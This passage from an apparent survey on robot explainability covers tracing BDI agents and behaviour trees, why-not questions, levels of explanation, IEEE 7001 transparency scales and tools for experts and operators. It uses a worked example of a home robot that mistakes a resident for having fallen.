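| 361 | 10 | Action hold(shoulder) |

The woman asks why the robot took hold of her shoulder. The function finds the action at step 361, in intention 10. To explain an action, the function searches back for the latest plan that was selected in the same intention and contains the action. It skips step 356, which is more recent but belongs to intention 4, and finds the plan at step 352.

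The rule for plan selection now requires two facts. The plan's condition was true at step 350, because the robot believed that the resident had fallen and had not answered. The goal of making her safe, added at step 347, had triggered the plan. The function stops here, at the first cut-off point. With a suitable dictionary, the robot could answer: "I took hold of your shoulder because it was part of a plan I had selected. I selected the plan because I wanted to make you safe, and I believed you had fallen and had not answered."

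If she clicks on "I believed you had fallen", the function applies the rule for beliefs, reaches step 212 and answers that the robot perceived a fall. The chain ends there because the agent program treats a perception as an outside input with no cause. The mistake occurred one step further back, in the vision software, so the explanation can be faithful to every choice the agent made and still not reach the error. To continue the chain, the designers would have to link step 212 to the camera image and the fall detector's confidence and version.

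The answer also leaves out the plan to call the operator, although the tool recorded it at step 351. By default, a Gwendolen agent selects the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. A robot that chooses plans by comparing scores needs its own selection function, and its designers would have to add the scores to the trace.

### How Koeman and colleagues tested the button

Koeman and colleagues describe the tool as a prototype that still needs a full evaluation. They ran it on example programs from their software's tutorials and used these to refine the wording. In one example, the user can ask why a robot lifted some rubble, then click to ask why it believed it was at a certain location. They also turned on the tracing, without the explanations, for a second agent language that controls a small wheeled robot. This produced a usable but less readable record.

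The most realistic case was a prototype agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route according to the wind and the acceptable risk. Koeman and colleagues showed sample explanations to the agent's developers, who said they would be useful to the intended users. This approval was informal and came from people who already knew how the agent worked. No users took part in a trial. The intended users were experts in flying unmanned aircraft and inspecting offshore structures, so in CERNA's terms they are operators. The evaluation also didn't include anyone without training, like the woman on the carpet.

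Later work has kept the basic approach, including the 2026 tool by Yan and colleagues, which presents its log at several levels.

### Explaining a behaviour tree

The structure of a behaviour tree shows which action serves which purpose, although the tree has no list of beliefs to search. Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, use this structure to answer questions while the robot is working. They first simplify the tree into four levels: the goal, its subgoals, the steps towards each subgoal, and the actions within each step. To do this, they ignore nodes that only control repetition or repeat the name of a node below them.

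The program keeps track of which node is running, and finds most answers by moving up or down from there:

| Question | Where the program finds the answer |
|---|---|
| What are you doing? | The name of the running node |
| Why are you doing this? | The nearest node above it with a different name |
| What is your subgoal? | The nearest node above it that starts a subtree |
| What is your goal? | The top of the tree |
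| How do you achieve your goal or subgoal? | The first named steps below that goal or subgoal |

Han and colleagues applied the algorithms to a robot that collects gearbox parts and places a large gear in a machine. When asked why it is doing something, the robot can answer "I scan scene for collision avoidance in order to insert large gear." They also applied the algorithms to a simulated taxi, where the answer "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger" showed how much the method depends on good names.

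Another algorithm explains failures. It looks for places where the robot retried something or switched to an alternative, then searches below them for the action or condition that failed. If the robot cannot raise its torso to look at the chuck, the part of the machine that holds the gear, it answers "I could not detect chuck because lift torso failed" and adds which attempt it is on.

These case studies show what the algorithms produce for particular nodes. Han and colleagues wrote that they still needed a study with non-expert users, and that nobody had yet established which questions people would ask a robot. The household study by Wachowiak and colleagues has since provided some evidence about those questions.

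This method answers a why-question by giving the robot's purpose. During the false rescue, the home robot would explain that it was taking hold of the shoulder in order to assist. It would not explain why it had stopped tidying, because the algorithm reads the names above the running node and ignores the conditions *person fallen?* and *no answer?* beside it. The designers could add those conditions to the answer if the robot had saved their results from the tick when it switched.

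The failure algorithm could also mislead, because it assumes that a robot moves to the second option of a fallback only because something went wrong with the first. The home robot moves from rescue to tidying whenever nobody has fallen. Unless tidying has its own subtree, the robot would tell a resident who asked whether anything was wrong that it "could not" do its job because *person fallen?* had failed.

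### Why "why not?" is harder

The operator might ask, "Why didn't you call me first?" The trace contains no call to start from, so to answer, a tool must examine plans or code that the robot never ran and find where a call could have occurred. There may be several such places, and many moments when the robot could have reached them.

To answer a "why didn't" question, the Java Whyline first checks whether the missing event did happen, because programmers often overlook things on the screen. If it did not, the tool searches the program for every route to the instruction that should have run and finds what blocked each one, such as a condition that was true when it should have been false. Ko and Myers report that these searches could take up to about a minute. Participants asked no "why didn't" questions in the first task and at most two each in the second, although such questions had often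 been the majority in earlier studies. Ko and Myers could not tell whether participants were put off by the delay, had not noticed the option, or did not need it.

Winikoff narrows the search to plans for the goal the agent was pursuing. If one of them contains the missing step, there are three possible explanations: the plan's condition was false, the agent selected the plan but it failed before reaching the step, or another plan came first and succeeded. For the home robot, the first might mean that the connection to the monitoring centre was down, and the second that the robot started the plan but could not complete a step before the call. The third is closest to the invented case, since the robot ranked assisting higher.

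Missing beliefs are harder to explain. Hindriks treats "why did you not believe this?" as equivalent to "why did you believe the opposite?" Winikoff objects that the agent may lack a belief because a step that would have produced it never happened. The tool can list such steps, but Winikoff calls these explanations speculative and suggests giving them mainly on request. If the woman asks why the robot didn't believe that she had answered, the trace may contain only "no answer in 10 seconds". The agent's log would look the same whether she was silent or the radio drowned her out.

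### A robot that explains rejected actions

Why-not questions are easier to answer if the program contains explicit rules about what is impossible. In *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota and Sridharan (2020) built such a system for Baxter, a two-armed robot that stacked objects on a table. The system plans by reasoning logically from rules such as "an object below another object cannot be picked up".

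When someone asks why the robot did not take a certain action, the program finds the rules that forbid the action and checks whether their conditions held at that moment. For example, when someone asks why it did not put a blue cube on a tennis ball, the robot answers, "Because the tennis ball has an irregular surface."

The program explains a belief through what Mota and Sridharan call belief tracing. It finds the rules that could have produced the belief and checks which ones had their conditions met. It then explains those conditions in the same way, until no rule applies. The result is a tree with the belief at the top and observations or basic facts at the bottom. For example, the robot may believe that an object is unstable because it has a small base, and that it has a small base because it is a big object resting on a small one.

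To explain an action the robot did take, the program checks both earlier and later events in the trace. For example, the robot picked up a blue block because it later had to pick up the orange one underneath. Koeman and colleagues' function would cite only the plan that contained the action, even if the action's purpose was to make a later one possible.

Mota and Sridharan tested the system with 400 questions about real scenes and another 400 about simulated ones, and compared the facts in each answer with those they expected. In the real scenes, answers to why-not questions contained all the expected facts, and about 96% of the facts given were relevant. Both figures were 94% for questions about why the robot took an action, so why-not questions were no harder for this robot. But when the researchers withheld rules that the robot had learned, its why-not answers contained only 69% of the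 expected facts, because it could not cite the missing rules. The scores measure agreement with the researchers' expected answers, and nobody outside the project judged whether the explanations helped.

The method would not fully answer the operator's question, because no rule prevented the home robot from calling and the call only scored lower. Explaining a choice between two permitted actions requires a record of the comparison, or stored conditions like those in Temel's framework.

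### Finding the disagreement through dialogue

A person who asks "why not?" usually has a reason to expect something else. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, propose that the robot find out that reason. The person and the robot each have a version of what the robot believed, which plans it had and in what order it preferred them. They compare these versions piece by piece until they find a difference.

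In one example, a planetary rover stops at a waypoint and does not go on to collect a sample. The questioner asks why it did not move. The rover asks why it should have moved, and the questioner names a plan and the three beliefs that the plan requires. The rover agrees that it was at the waypoint and that it had the goal of reaching the sample. It disagrees that the terrain was safe, because at time 15 it had perceived that the terrain was no longer safe. The explanation consists only of this observation, which the questioner had missed.

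In another example, a robot has to inspect the walls of a storage site and the barrels in it. Both inspections are due, and the robot begins with the barrels. The two sides agree on the facts, and the dialogue ends when the questioner states that the wall inspection has priority. The dialogue can also end when one side names a plan that the other does not have.

Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, because participants cannot repeat a move and each line of questioning moves back through the trace until it reaches the start. They also prove that if the participants disagree about which action the agent took, some dialogue will lead to the cause of the disagreement, whether that is a missing plan, a different order of preference or a different perception. In the worst case, the number of moves grows with the number of plans, the number of beliefs in a plan's condition and the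 length of the trace, so a robot that has been running all day would need to be selective.

The proofs assume that both sides apply the plans correctly. Dennis and Oren acknowledge that people forget beliefs and overlook rules, and they leave it to others to translate the exchange into everyday language. Their sample dialogues label one speaker "human", but two software agents produced them, so the method's value to people is untested.

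Even so, dialogue addresses the problem of choosing among several true answers, which the other methods leave open. Both the woman and the operator could ask why the robot didn't call for help before touching her. The woman would say that she was looking for an earring, and the robot would find that she disagrees with it about whether she had fallen. The operator might accept that the robot believed she had fallen, but expect it to call before any physical contact. That disagreement is about the order of the two plans, and a better fall detector would not resolve it. The robot would have to question each of them before answering, and a woman who has just sprained her wrist may not want to be asked why she expected something else.

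## One trace, three levels of explanation

The woman, the operator and the expert may all ask why the robot took hold of her shoulder. A tool would answer all of them from the same trace, but in different words. It could tell the woman "I thought you had fallen", but the expert would need a detail such as "fall detector 4.2 returned 0.83" to find the fault, and that detail would not help the woman. This is why CERNA asked for explanations at several levels.

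A level of explanation is the vocabulary and amount of detail in which a tool gives an explanation, chosen for one audience. It is tempting to picture levels as points on a single scale from simple to technical. But vocabulary and detail can vary separately, as four answers to the same question show:

| | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday words | "I thought you had fallen." | "I saw you lie down and took it for a fall. I asked if you were all right and heard no answer for ten seconds, but the radio was on. I could have called the monitoring centre and waited. I rated helping you at once slightly higher." |
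| Technical terms | "Person fallen: 0.83, threshold 0.80." | "Image 81,442, fall detector 4.2: person fallen, 0.83, threshold 0.80. No answer in 10 s, background noise high. Assist 0.74, call operator 0.69. Assist selected." |

The long answer in everyday words mentions the radio and the rejected call, which the short technical answer leaves out.

People also use "level" for what a person wants to do with an explanation. At 15:04:23 the operator has to decide whether to stop the arm, so the explanation has to give the robot's current action and the belief behind it. The next morning the same operator has to decide whether to withdraw the other robots, so the explanation has to give the software version and threshold that the robots share. Both explanations could be one line long and use the same vocabulary.

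### The verbalization space

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, made vocabulary and detail separate settings. Their robot escorted visitors and carried objects through three linked university buildings, and they wanted it to describe its journeys to different people. They call the range of possible descriptions the "verbalization space" and give it three parameters:

- **Abstraction** sets the vocabulary. Level 1 uses map coordinates, level 2 uses distances, times and turning angles, level 3 uses left turns, right turns and straight stretches, and level 4 uses named places such as corridors and kitchens.
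- **Specificity** sets the amount of detail. A "general picture" gives the start, the finish and the total distance or time. A "summary" gives the same for each floor, and a "detailed narrative" covers every stretch of the route.
- **Locality** sets the part of the journey to describe, which can be the whole route, one building or floor, or the area around a landmark.

These settings allow 36 combinations. For each one, the program chooses the vocabulary, labels the route with the matching terms, extracts the part the person asked about and divides it into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then".

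On one route, the robot travelled from an office on the third floor to another on the seventh. For a researcher who wants every step described using named places, the account begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues past the lift, a bridge and a kitchen. A person who walked with the robot and wants only the distance on the seventh floor gets "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." The researcher's account uses everyday vocabulary and the companion's uses measurements, although a single scale from user to expert would suggest the reverse.

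Rosenthal and colleagues generated all 36 descriptions for 24 routes and counted the words. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, compared with 14 to 21 for summaries and 10 to 18 for general pictures. The settings affect each other a little, since place names take up more words than distances, and the summary and the general picture are identical for a journey on one floor.

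The count shows that the program varies its output, but nobody tested which version people preferred or understood. The program also treated planned and completed routes alike, so it could write "I traveled" about a distance the robot had only planned. The descriptions give the robot's route but not the reasons for it.

Scheltinga, a robotics student in Delft, later varied audience and length independently in explanations of failures. In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a simulated robot drives between waypoints and sometimes fails, for instance because a waypoint lies inside an obstacle. One language model explains the failure from the ROS log. A second rewrites the explanation in six versions, with a short, medium and long one each for experts and non-experts.

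Three language models then rated how well each version suited each audience, on a scale from 1 to 7. The short version written for non-experts scored 4.66 when rated for experts, the medium one 3.87 and the long one 2.36. This suggests that a short explanation can serve several audiences, while a longer one has to be written for a specific one. The long version scored highest for non-experts, although Scheltinga notes that language models tend to favour longer answers when they act as judges. The 17 people in a separate check all had training in robotics, so no non-expert rated any of the explanations.

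Other designers use a single setting to control both the amount of detail and how technical the language is. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, give a household robot three modes of narration. "Alert" mode reports only what needs the person's attention. "Info" mode summarises what the robot observes, does and plans, without numbers or the names of parts, and "debug" mode adds those. Three modes are easy to choose from, but none gives full detail in everyday words.

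All three modes also depend on the same selection of "key events" from the recorded data, so even debug mode cannot show data from a moment outside that selection. In a test on recordings of household tasks, one setting reduced an average of about 1,018 frames to 251 and captured 74% of the failures.

### How one level is built from another

Yan and colleagues define an implementation level for developers, a design level for software architects and a domain level for end users. They build the first level from the log of a BDI agent, and each later level from the one below it. At each level, the program turns the log into a "narrative", a sequence of events written as sentences. An explanation is the part of the narrative that describes what caused the event the person asks about.

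Formally, level *i* is a triple:

L*ᵢ* = ⟨E*ᵢ*, b*ᵢ*, ρ*ᵢ*⟩

- E*ᵢ* is the set of events that the level can mention, so it fixes the vocabulary.
- b*ᵢ* is a mapping to the level below. For each event at level *i*, it gives the lower-level events that the event stands for.
- ρ*ᵢ* is the explanation relation. For each event, it gives the events at the same level that explain it.

The implementation level is level 0 and comes directly from the log. At the two higher levels, b*ᵢ*(*e*) must never be empty, so a narrative cannot contain an event that nothing in the log supports. For example, the design-level event "new intention" stands for "plan selected" followed by "intention created" at the implementation level, possibly with other events between them. The explanation relation stays within one level, so a user never receives a reason in a programmer's terms.

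A further condition keeps the levels consistent. Suppose that event *c* explains event *e* at the higher level. Then every lower-level event behind *c* must help explain every lower-level event behind *e*:

if *c* ∈ ρ*ᵢ*(*e*), *c′* ∈ b*ᵢ*(*c*) and *e′* ∈ b*ᵢ*(*e*), then *c′* ∈ ρ*ᵢ*₋₁(*e′*)

Under this condition, the home robot could tell the woman "I took hold of you because I believed you had fallen" only if the developer's narrative linked the same action to the same belief. The manufacturer could not give her a more soothing reason than the one the program used. But the domain level need not include everything in the developer's narrative, so it could leave out the rejected call to the operator and still satisfy the condition.

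Taken literally, the condition is too strict for Yan and colleagues' own definitions. At their design level, a new intention explains each action the agent executes, so the condition requires "plan selected" and "intention created" to explain the action at the implementation level too. But the explanation relation at that level returns only goal-creation events. "Intention created" also underlies both the new intention and the executed action, so it would have to explain itself. Yan and colleagues present the lower-level relation as a simple example that others can improve. A working tool would need a richer relation and a weaker condition, perhaps one that requires each higher-level cause to match some event further back in the lower-level chain.

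### A refused beer at three levels

The main example comes from a textbook on Jason, a BDI programming language. A domestic robot brings its owner beer from the fridge and orders more from a supermarket when the fridge is empty. In the story, the Department of Health allows ten beers a day, so the robot refuses when the owner asks for an eleventh.

At the **implementation level**, the narrative has twelve entries, full of programming terms. The agent starts a reasoning cycle, receives the message "has(owner,beer)", creates a goal with that name and lists the available plans with their conditions. It selects a plan, creates intention 59, assembles the text of the refusal and sends it. A developer can check each step against the code.

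The automatic explanation is less helpful than the narrative. It links every event to the goal behind it, so the answer to "why did you send the refusal?" would be that the agent had created the goal of the owner having a beer. The actual reason, the condition "too much beer", appears a few lines away in the list of plans.

**Design level.** These entries use the general vocabulary of beliefs, goals and intentions, which would apply to agents written in other languages:

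1. The agent adopts the goal that the owner has a beer.
2. It cannot accomplish the goal because no plan applies.
3. It forms an intention to handle the failure, using the plan "too_much_beer".
4. It tells the owner that this would be too much beer.

If an architect asks why the agent told the owner this, the answer is the intention in the third entry. An earlier workshop paper, *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023), used first-person sentences at this level, such as "I have a new desire", so that readers could put themselves in the agent's place. The later version is impersonal.

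The **domain level** leaves out plans and intentions, and only three events remain: the robot received a request for a beer, found that the daily limit ruled it out, and refused. If the owner asks why the robot refused, the answer is the daily limit.

The sample narratives are not entirely consistent. The lowest-level one ends with the agent removing the goal "because the goal is achieved", although the owner has no beer and, according to the design-level narrative, the agent could not accomplish the goal. Presumably Jason marks a goal as achieved once the plan for handling its failure has finished. A developer may know this convention, but an owner who read that line would be baffled. To produce an explanation for users, somebody therefore has to translate the log entries as well as shorten the log.

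Descriptive names matter too. When Yan and colleagues ran their tool on the example, the output listed the plan as "p__3", apparently an automatic label, rather than "too_much_beer".

The printed program also contains a small error that the paper does not mention. The robot refuses a request only if it has already served more than ten beers. It therefore brings an eleventh, and at the next request announces that it may not give the owner more than ten. The domain-level explanation correctly gives the limit as the reason for the refusal, but does not show that the robot has already exceeded it.

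### What the prototype covers

The prototype produces explanations at the implementation and design levels, both of which are for people who build software. It works offline, so an operator watching a robot's arm move could not use it in time. After a run, someone uploads the log files to a web page, chooses an agent and a level, and clicks on an event to see its explanation.

The domain level, which the woman would need, exists only as hand-written tables. Somebody has to list the events users care about, decide which ones explain which, and specify the design-level patterns that produce each event. For the beer example, Yan and colleagues list eight types of event, three explanation links and two mapping rules, and call the rules incomplete. Neither rule produces "daily limit not validated", the event meant to explain the refusal. Yan and colleagues suggest taking such events from the descriptions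 of desired behaviour that developers write before programming. A robot with many tasks would need many such tables, and designers might disagree about them.

The tool helps with some programming errors. In one test, Yan and colleagues removed the line that updates the robot's belief about the fridge after a delivery. The narrative showed that the robot kept ordering beer because it had selected the plan for an empty fridge. In another test, they removed the instruction to open the fridge door. The tool reported that the goal had failed because the action "get beer" had failed, but it could not show that the door was shut, because the log does not cover the agent's surroundings.

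The tool also cannot answer "why not?" questions. Each agent has its own narrative, so anyone who wants to understand an exchange between the robot and the supermarket has to match up two narratives by hand. No users had tried it when the article appeared.

### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

Unlike CERNA's recommendation, the IEEE 7001-2021 standard sets out requirements that an assessor can mark as present or absent. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of an action, decision or behaviour from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must also have a form and level of abstraction that are meaningful to that stakeholder. By this definition, a manufacturer that sends the woman the complete log has not made the robot transparent to her. The draft defines explainability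 more narrowly, as the extent to which non-experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making.

The standard names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. Here "level" has yet another meaning, since it measures how much the designers provide for a group and not the vocabulary they use. The scales for two of the groups, as applied to robots, are:

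| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in speech or text | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
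| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined in the 2021 paper | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The final draft filled the gap at level 5 for users. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) report in *Mind The Gap* that it asks for a continuous explanation of the system's behaviour that adapts to the user's needs and context. It also replaced "honest" with "truthful" in the definition of transparency. Schor and colleagues found no significant changes in the relevant parts between that draft and the standard published in March 2022.

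Only the scale for investigators is cumulative, so a manufacturer may offer users a "why" function without a manual. But if the manufacturer records every reason for the false rescue in its own format, the robot gets no further than level 2 on the investigators' scale. Winfield and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was not yet a standard log format for robots in general.

The difference between levels 2 and 4 can decide whether an investigation succeeds. The IEEE Standards Association, in *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, describes driverless cars whose simple recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

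The standard treats the scales as independent, so a robot could reach level 3 for users by answering "why did you just do that?" but stay at level 0 for investigators because it keeps no record. Nobody could then check whether its answers were true.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want manufacturers to state the level for each group. The appropriate levels depend on a risk assessment. In their example, a fictional company plans a cleaning robot for hospitals and chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and level 3 for investigators. The company does not consider a record of reasons essential, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a home robot that can decide to take hold of a person should record its reasons.

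Some designers doubt that the levels for users help much in practice. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. Each interviewee considered one of the first three levels for either a credit-scoring system or a video site's content moderation. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. One asked about level 3, "which granularity do you go for?" The standard requires an answer to "why?" but leaves its vocabulary and detail to the designer. Neither system was a robot, so robot designers might judge the levels differently.

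### Where CERNA's audiences fit

The three schemes divide people up differently:

| Person | CERNA | Yan and colleagues | IEEE 7001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the robot | Expert | Implementation level | Applies the standard |
| Software architect | Expert | Design level | Applies the standard |
| Operator at the monitoring centre | Operator | No separate level | User |
| Woman on the carpet | User | Domain level | User |
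| Visiting neighbour | None | None | General public and bystanders |
| Accident investigator | Probably expert | None | Accident investigators |

The later schemes serve operators worst. Yan and colleagues give developers and architects a level each but give none to professionals who supervise a robot. IEEE 7001 defines users broadly enough to include people with either brief or daily contact with a robot, and the hospital example counts the cleaning robot's operators as users. Yet on the scale for users, only the continuous explanation at level 5 comes close to answering an operator's urgent questions as events unfold.

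Among experts, IEEE 7001 distinguishes certifiers, who examine a robot before it goes into use, from investigators, who examine it after something has gone wrong. The standard has no separate transparency scale for developers, perhaps because they were assumed to be able to look inside the system already.

### People who fit no single level

In the rehabilitation unit where the robot patrols and alerts staff, a nurse uses it professionally, as an operator does, but also benefits from it without knowing how it works inside, as a user does. When an alert arrives, the nurse needs to see the location and the robot's confidence at a glance. Later, a patient may ask why the robot stopped beside the bed at night, and the nurse will need an explanation in everyday words to pass on. A tool that sets the level of explanation from the nurse's login will get one of these situations wrong, so it would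 do better to set the level by task.

A bystander, such as a neighbour in the living room during the false rescue, neither operates the robot nor benefits from it, so CERNA's scheme has no place for them. IEEE 7001 does include bystanders, but as Winfield and colleagues describe the scale for this group, it concerns whether people can tell that the system is a machine and what data it records about them, not why it acts.

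The neighbour would understand any answer that the woman would, but a full answer might reveal that the robot was set to respond quickly because she had fallen twice that winter. The right explanation for the neighbour therefore depends on the woman's privacy as well as on vocabulary and detail. Winfield and colleagues see a similar conflict in a talking toy bear, whose explanations might disclose personal information about the child who owns it.

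An accident investigator may be a trained engineer and still not know this robot. Someone who has never used Jason would be slow to read a narrative written in its terms. The investigator also needs every detail, but only for the seconds around the injury, an unusual combination that Rosenthal and colleagues would call high specificity and narrow locality. The investigator may then have to restate the findings in plain language for a court.

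The woman may also want the expert's answer. She might be a retired programmer, or she might want to know how close the decision was before she lets the robot back into the living room. She could understand "My confidence was 0.83, and I act at 0.80" after one sentence of introduction. Scheltinga points out that non-experts sometimes want a long explanation for its thorough justification, while experts may want a short one if the problem is easy to fix. The robot can reasonably start with the explanation meant for users, but it shouldn't withhold the others just because she is labelled a user.

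### Letting people move between levels

Yan and colleagues' workshop paper raises the possibility of letting people switch between levels when they need to. This would help in the case of the eleventh beer. The owner could notice the error by counting the deliveries in the domain-level narrative, but could not find its cause there. The cause is a faulty comparison in the code, which a developer could find but would have no reason to look for until somebody had counted. If both of them could follow the same event from one level to the other, they could trace the owner's complaint directly to the faulty line of code.

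Moving to another level shows the same event in more or less detail, whereas clicking on part of an answer from the "why" button leads back to an earlier cause. For the woman, a step back from "I took hold of your shoulder" leads to "I believed you had fallen". A step down from that belief would lead to the image, the 0.83 and the version of the fall detector.

To do this, a tool needs a stored link between levels, such as the mapping b*ᵢ*. In the prototype's dashboard, a person chooses one level for the whole narrative. The same mapping could support a button on each event that opens the lower-level events behind it. The button would also help the operator report the false rescue to the manufacturer, since both could refer to the same entry while reading it in different words.

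One reason to restrict access to the lower levels is that they may contain images of other people or details that would help someone attack the robot. Winfield and colleagues also warn that explanations can make people overconfident in a system, and a screen full of precise numbers might do so even when the numbers are wrong. An operator can't browse through levels while the arm is moving, so the first answer on the screen still has to meet the operator's immediate needs.

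The adaptive explanation at IEEE's level 5 would make the choice automatically. That could save people from using a menu, but if the robot concluded from the woman's first question that she wanted a simple answer, she might never learn that a fuller one existed. In Rosenthal and colleagues' approach, people can state their preferences or a program can infer them. A designer could combine the two by letting the robot choose the first level and placing a "more detail" button beside the answer.

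## What experts and operators do with explanations

Experts and operators use explanations for different jobs. An expert has to find the cause of a fault and repair it. After the false rescue, the expert might change the fall detector, the threshold or the ranking of the two plans. The expert can take days to do this and test each repair by running the robot again. An operator has to know what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next and decide whether to step in. When the alert appears at 15:04:23, the operator has perhaps a second before the robot takes hold of the woman's shoulder.

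Researchers have mostly asked experts for their opinions, but they have measured operators' decisions in controlled experiments.

### Watching a plan run in ABOD3

ABOD3, a program for developers, displays a robot's plan while the robot carries it out, whereas a "why" button responds after someone asks a question. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, describe ABOD3 as an editor for reactive plans, in which software keeps rechecking conditions to choose the next action, much as in a behaviour tree. ABOD3 connects to Instinct, a planner that runs such plans on the small computers built into robots, and displays the actions Instinct chooses.

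The plan appears as a graph. Each element flashes when the planner calls it, and glows according to how many calls it has received. When the calls stop, the element dims over a period the developer sets, so someone who looks up a few seconds late can still see which parts of the plan were active. The graph also shows sensor information and progress towards the goal, and developers can hide whole branches to keep it readable. A planner may call plan elements thousands of times a minute, which Theodorou and colleagues consider too many calls for a system that only speaks to report.

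With ABOD3's predecessor, a developer had to save a plan, load it into the planner, test it, usually by reading log files, then return to the editor to correct it. ABOD3 combines these steps in one program. It can also play a recorded log alongside a video of the robot, which would help an expert investigate the false rescue. The expert would see the woman reach under the sofa as the tidying branch dimmed and the rescue branch began to flash, which would point to the condition *person fallen?*. The glow could mislead, though. The home robot checks *person fallen?* on every tick, so that condition would probably glow all day, whether or not anyone had fallen.

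Theodorou and colleagues report that an early version was useful for debugging, but they don't measure how much faster developers found faults with it. Their experiments tested untrained observers, who understood a robot better when they could watch the display.

### Visual debugging with 24 roboticists

Experts also need to see what the robot perceives. Many ROS developers use RViz, a program that draws sensor data, maps and planned paths as a 3D scene on a monitor. *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists* (Ikeda and Szafir, 2022) compared RViz with two alternatives. Eight roboticists used RViz, eight used a flat overhead map, and eight wore a headset that projected the data onto the room around them. All 24 had built at least one project in ROS.

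Each participant programmed a small wheeled robot to do two tasks. They had 30 minutes to make it detect a printed code 1.5 metres away, drive up to it and stop within 0.6 metres. They then had an hour to make it search a room for the code. Of the eight people in each group, six using RViz, four using the map and five using the headset completed the first task. Five in each group completed the second. The groups are too small for these differences to show that any tool is better. The second task is especially weak evidence because participants who had failed the first received help with their code or a working version of it.

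The participants' comments are more informative. Eleven said the display helped them check what the robot perceived or was doing, and ten said it helped them understand what was wrong with their code. One headset user discovered that the robot's estimate of its position had drifted and that the robot needed a restart, which reading the program would not have revealed. Another participant used RViz to rule out causes one by one, for instance by checking whether the robot was facing the target.

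Eight participants asked for a way to preview the robot's route and review its past behaviour. ROS already has graphical tools for replaying recorded data (a "bag"), but only three participants said they used those tools for debugging. Developers may therefore not open a good trace if they need a separate program to view it.

More graphics sometimes hindered users. In RViz, old paths covered the current one. Headset users had to keep turning between the robot and the computer. One waited for the robot to move after the program had stopped with an error that appeared only on the computer screen.

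Every group had a visual tool, so the experiment cannot show that visual tools work better than text logs. Twenty of the 24 participants said they also debugged by printing values as text.

### How experts explain a robot's movements

Experts who have seen a fault still have to explain it, and motion planners make this difficult. A motion planner computes how a robot should move its body and joints to reach a goal without hitting anything, and it usually returns only a path or a bare failure message. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues surveyed 29 people with at least a year's experience of motion planners, 26 of whom were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or university faculty.

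Some of the experts' explanations concerned the planning method, such as a software bug or too little computing time. They gave most of these when the questionnaire asked for typical reasons for failures and unexpected movements. When it asked which explanations would be useful, many answers concerned the physical problem, such as an object that was too far away, so even experts do not always want the most technical account. Participants also wanted pictures, for example of where the path they had expected would hit an obstacle.

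Many of the experts look for a cause by running the planner again with one thing changed. They remove a constraint, allow more computing time or choose a different starting point. If the planner then succeeds, the change may explain the original failure. This is similar to replaying a trace with variations, and both depend on what the trace has saved.

Brandão and colleagues also asked experts to criticise four program-generated explanations. According to one, a planner had chosen the longer of two paths because it had too little computing time, and would have found the shorter one if given more than 30 seconds. Three experts wanted to know why the shorter path took so long to find. One wrote that running time "is usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem".

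According to a second explanation, the robot could not reach its target without breaking speed limits or hitting something, but the problem would be solvable if the speed limit were removed and the target moved by 0.15 metres. Again, three experts asked why the requirements conflicted. According to a third explanation, the planner's first guess at a solution was at fault. Most critics replied that the planner should have tried another guess, so the explanation had drawn attention to a weakness that designers could remove.

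Seven of the 29 wanted explanations to suggest what to change. For the false rescue, a tool could suggest raising the threshold to 0.85. That suggestion helps to identify the cause of the mistake, but an expert should hesitate to make the change, because a higher threshold could also cause the robot to miss real falls.

The questionnaire did not test whether any of these explanations help experts repair robots faster. The Whyline experiment provides better evidence that tracing tools speed up the search for faults, although its participants worked on ordinary software.

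### What to put on an operator's screen

Operators rarely have time to rerun anything. The most widely used model of what they need comes from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. It builds on the idea of situation awareness, which is a person's ability to perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. Researchers often measure this by pausing a simulation to ask questions. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), for example, the simulation paused five times while each of 66 people supervised driverless ground vehicles, and they answered one question on each of the three parts of situation awareness.

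The army model divides the information on the screen in a similar way. Its "levels" are types of information, not degrees of technical detail. For the home robot, they might look like this just after the decision to assist (the wording and the prediction are invented):

| Level | Information | Example at 15:04:17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Resident needs help. About to approach her and turn her on her side. |
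| 2 | Reasons and constraints | I believe she has fallen. No answer in 10 seconds. Assisting ranked slightly above calling you. |
| 3 | Expected outcome and its uncertainty | Resident on her side in about 15 seconds. Background noise may have hidden an answer. |

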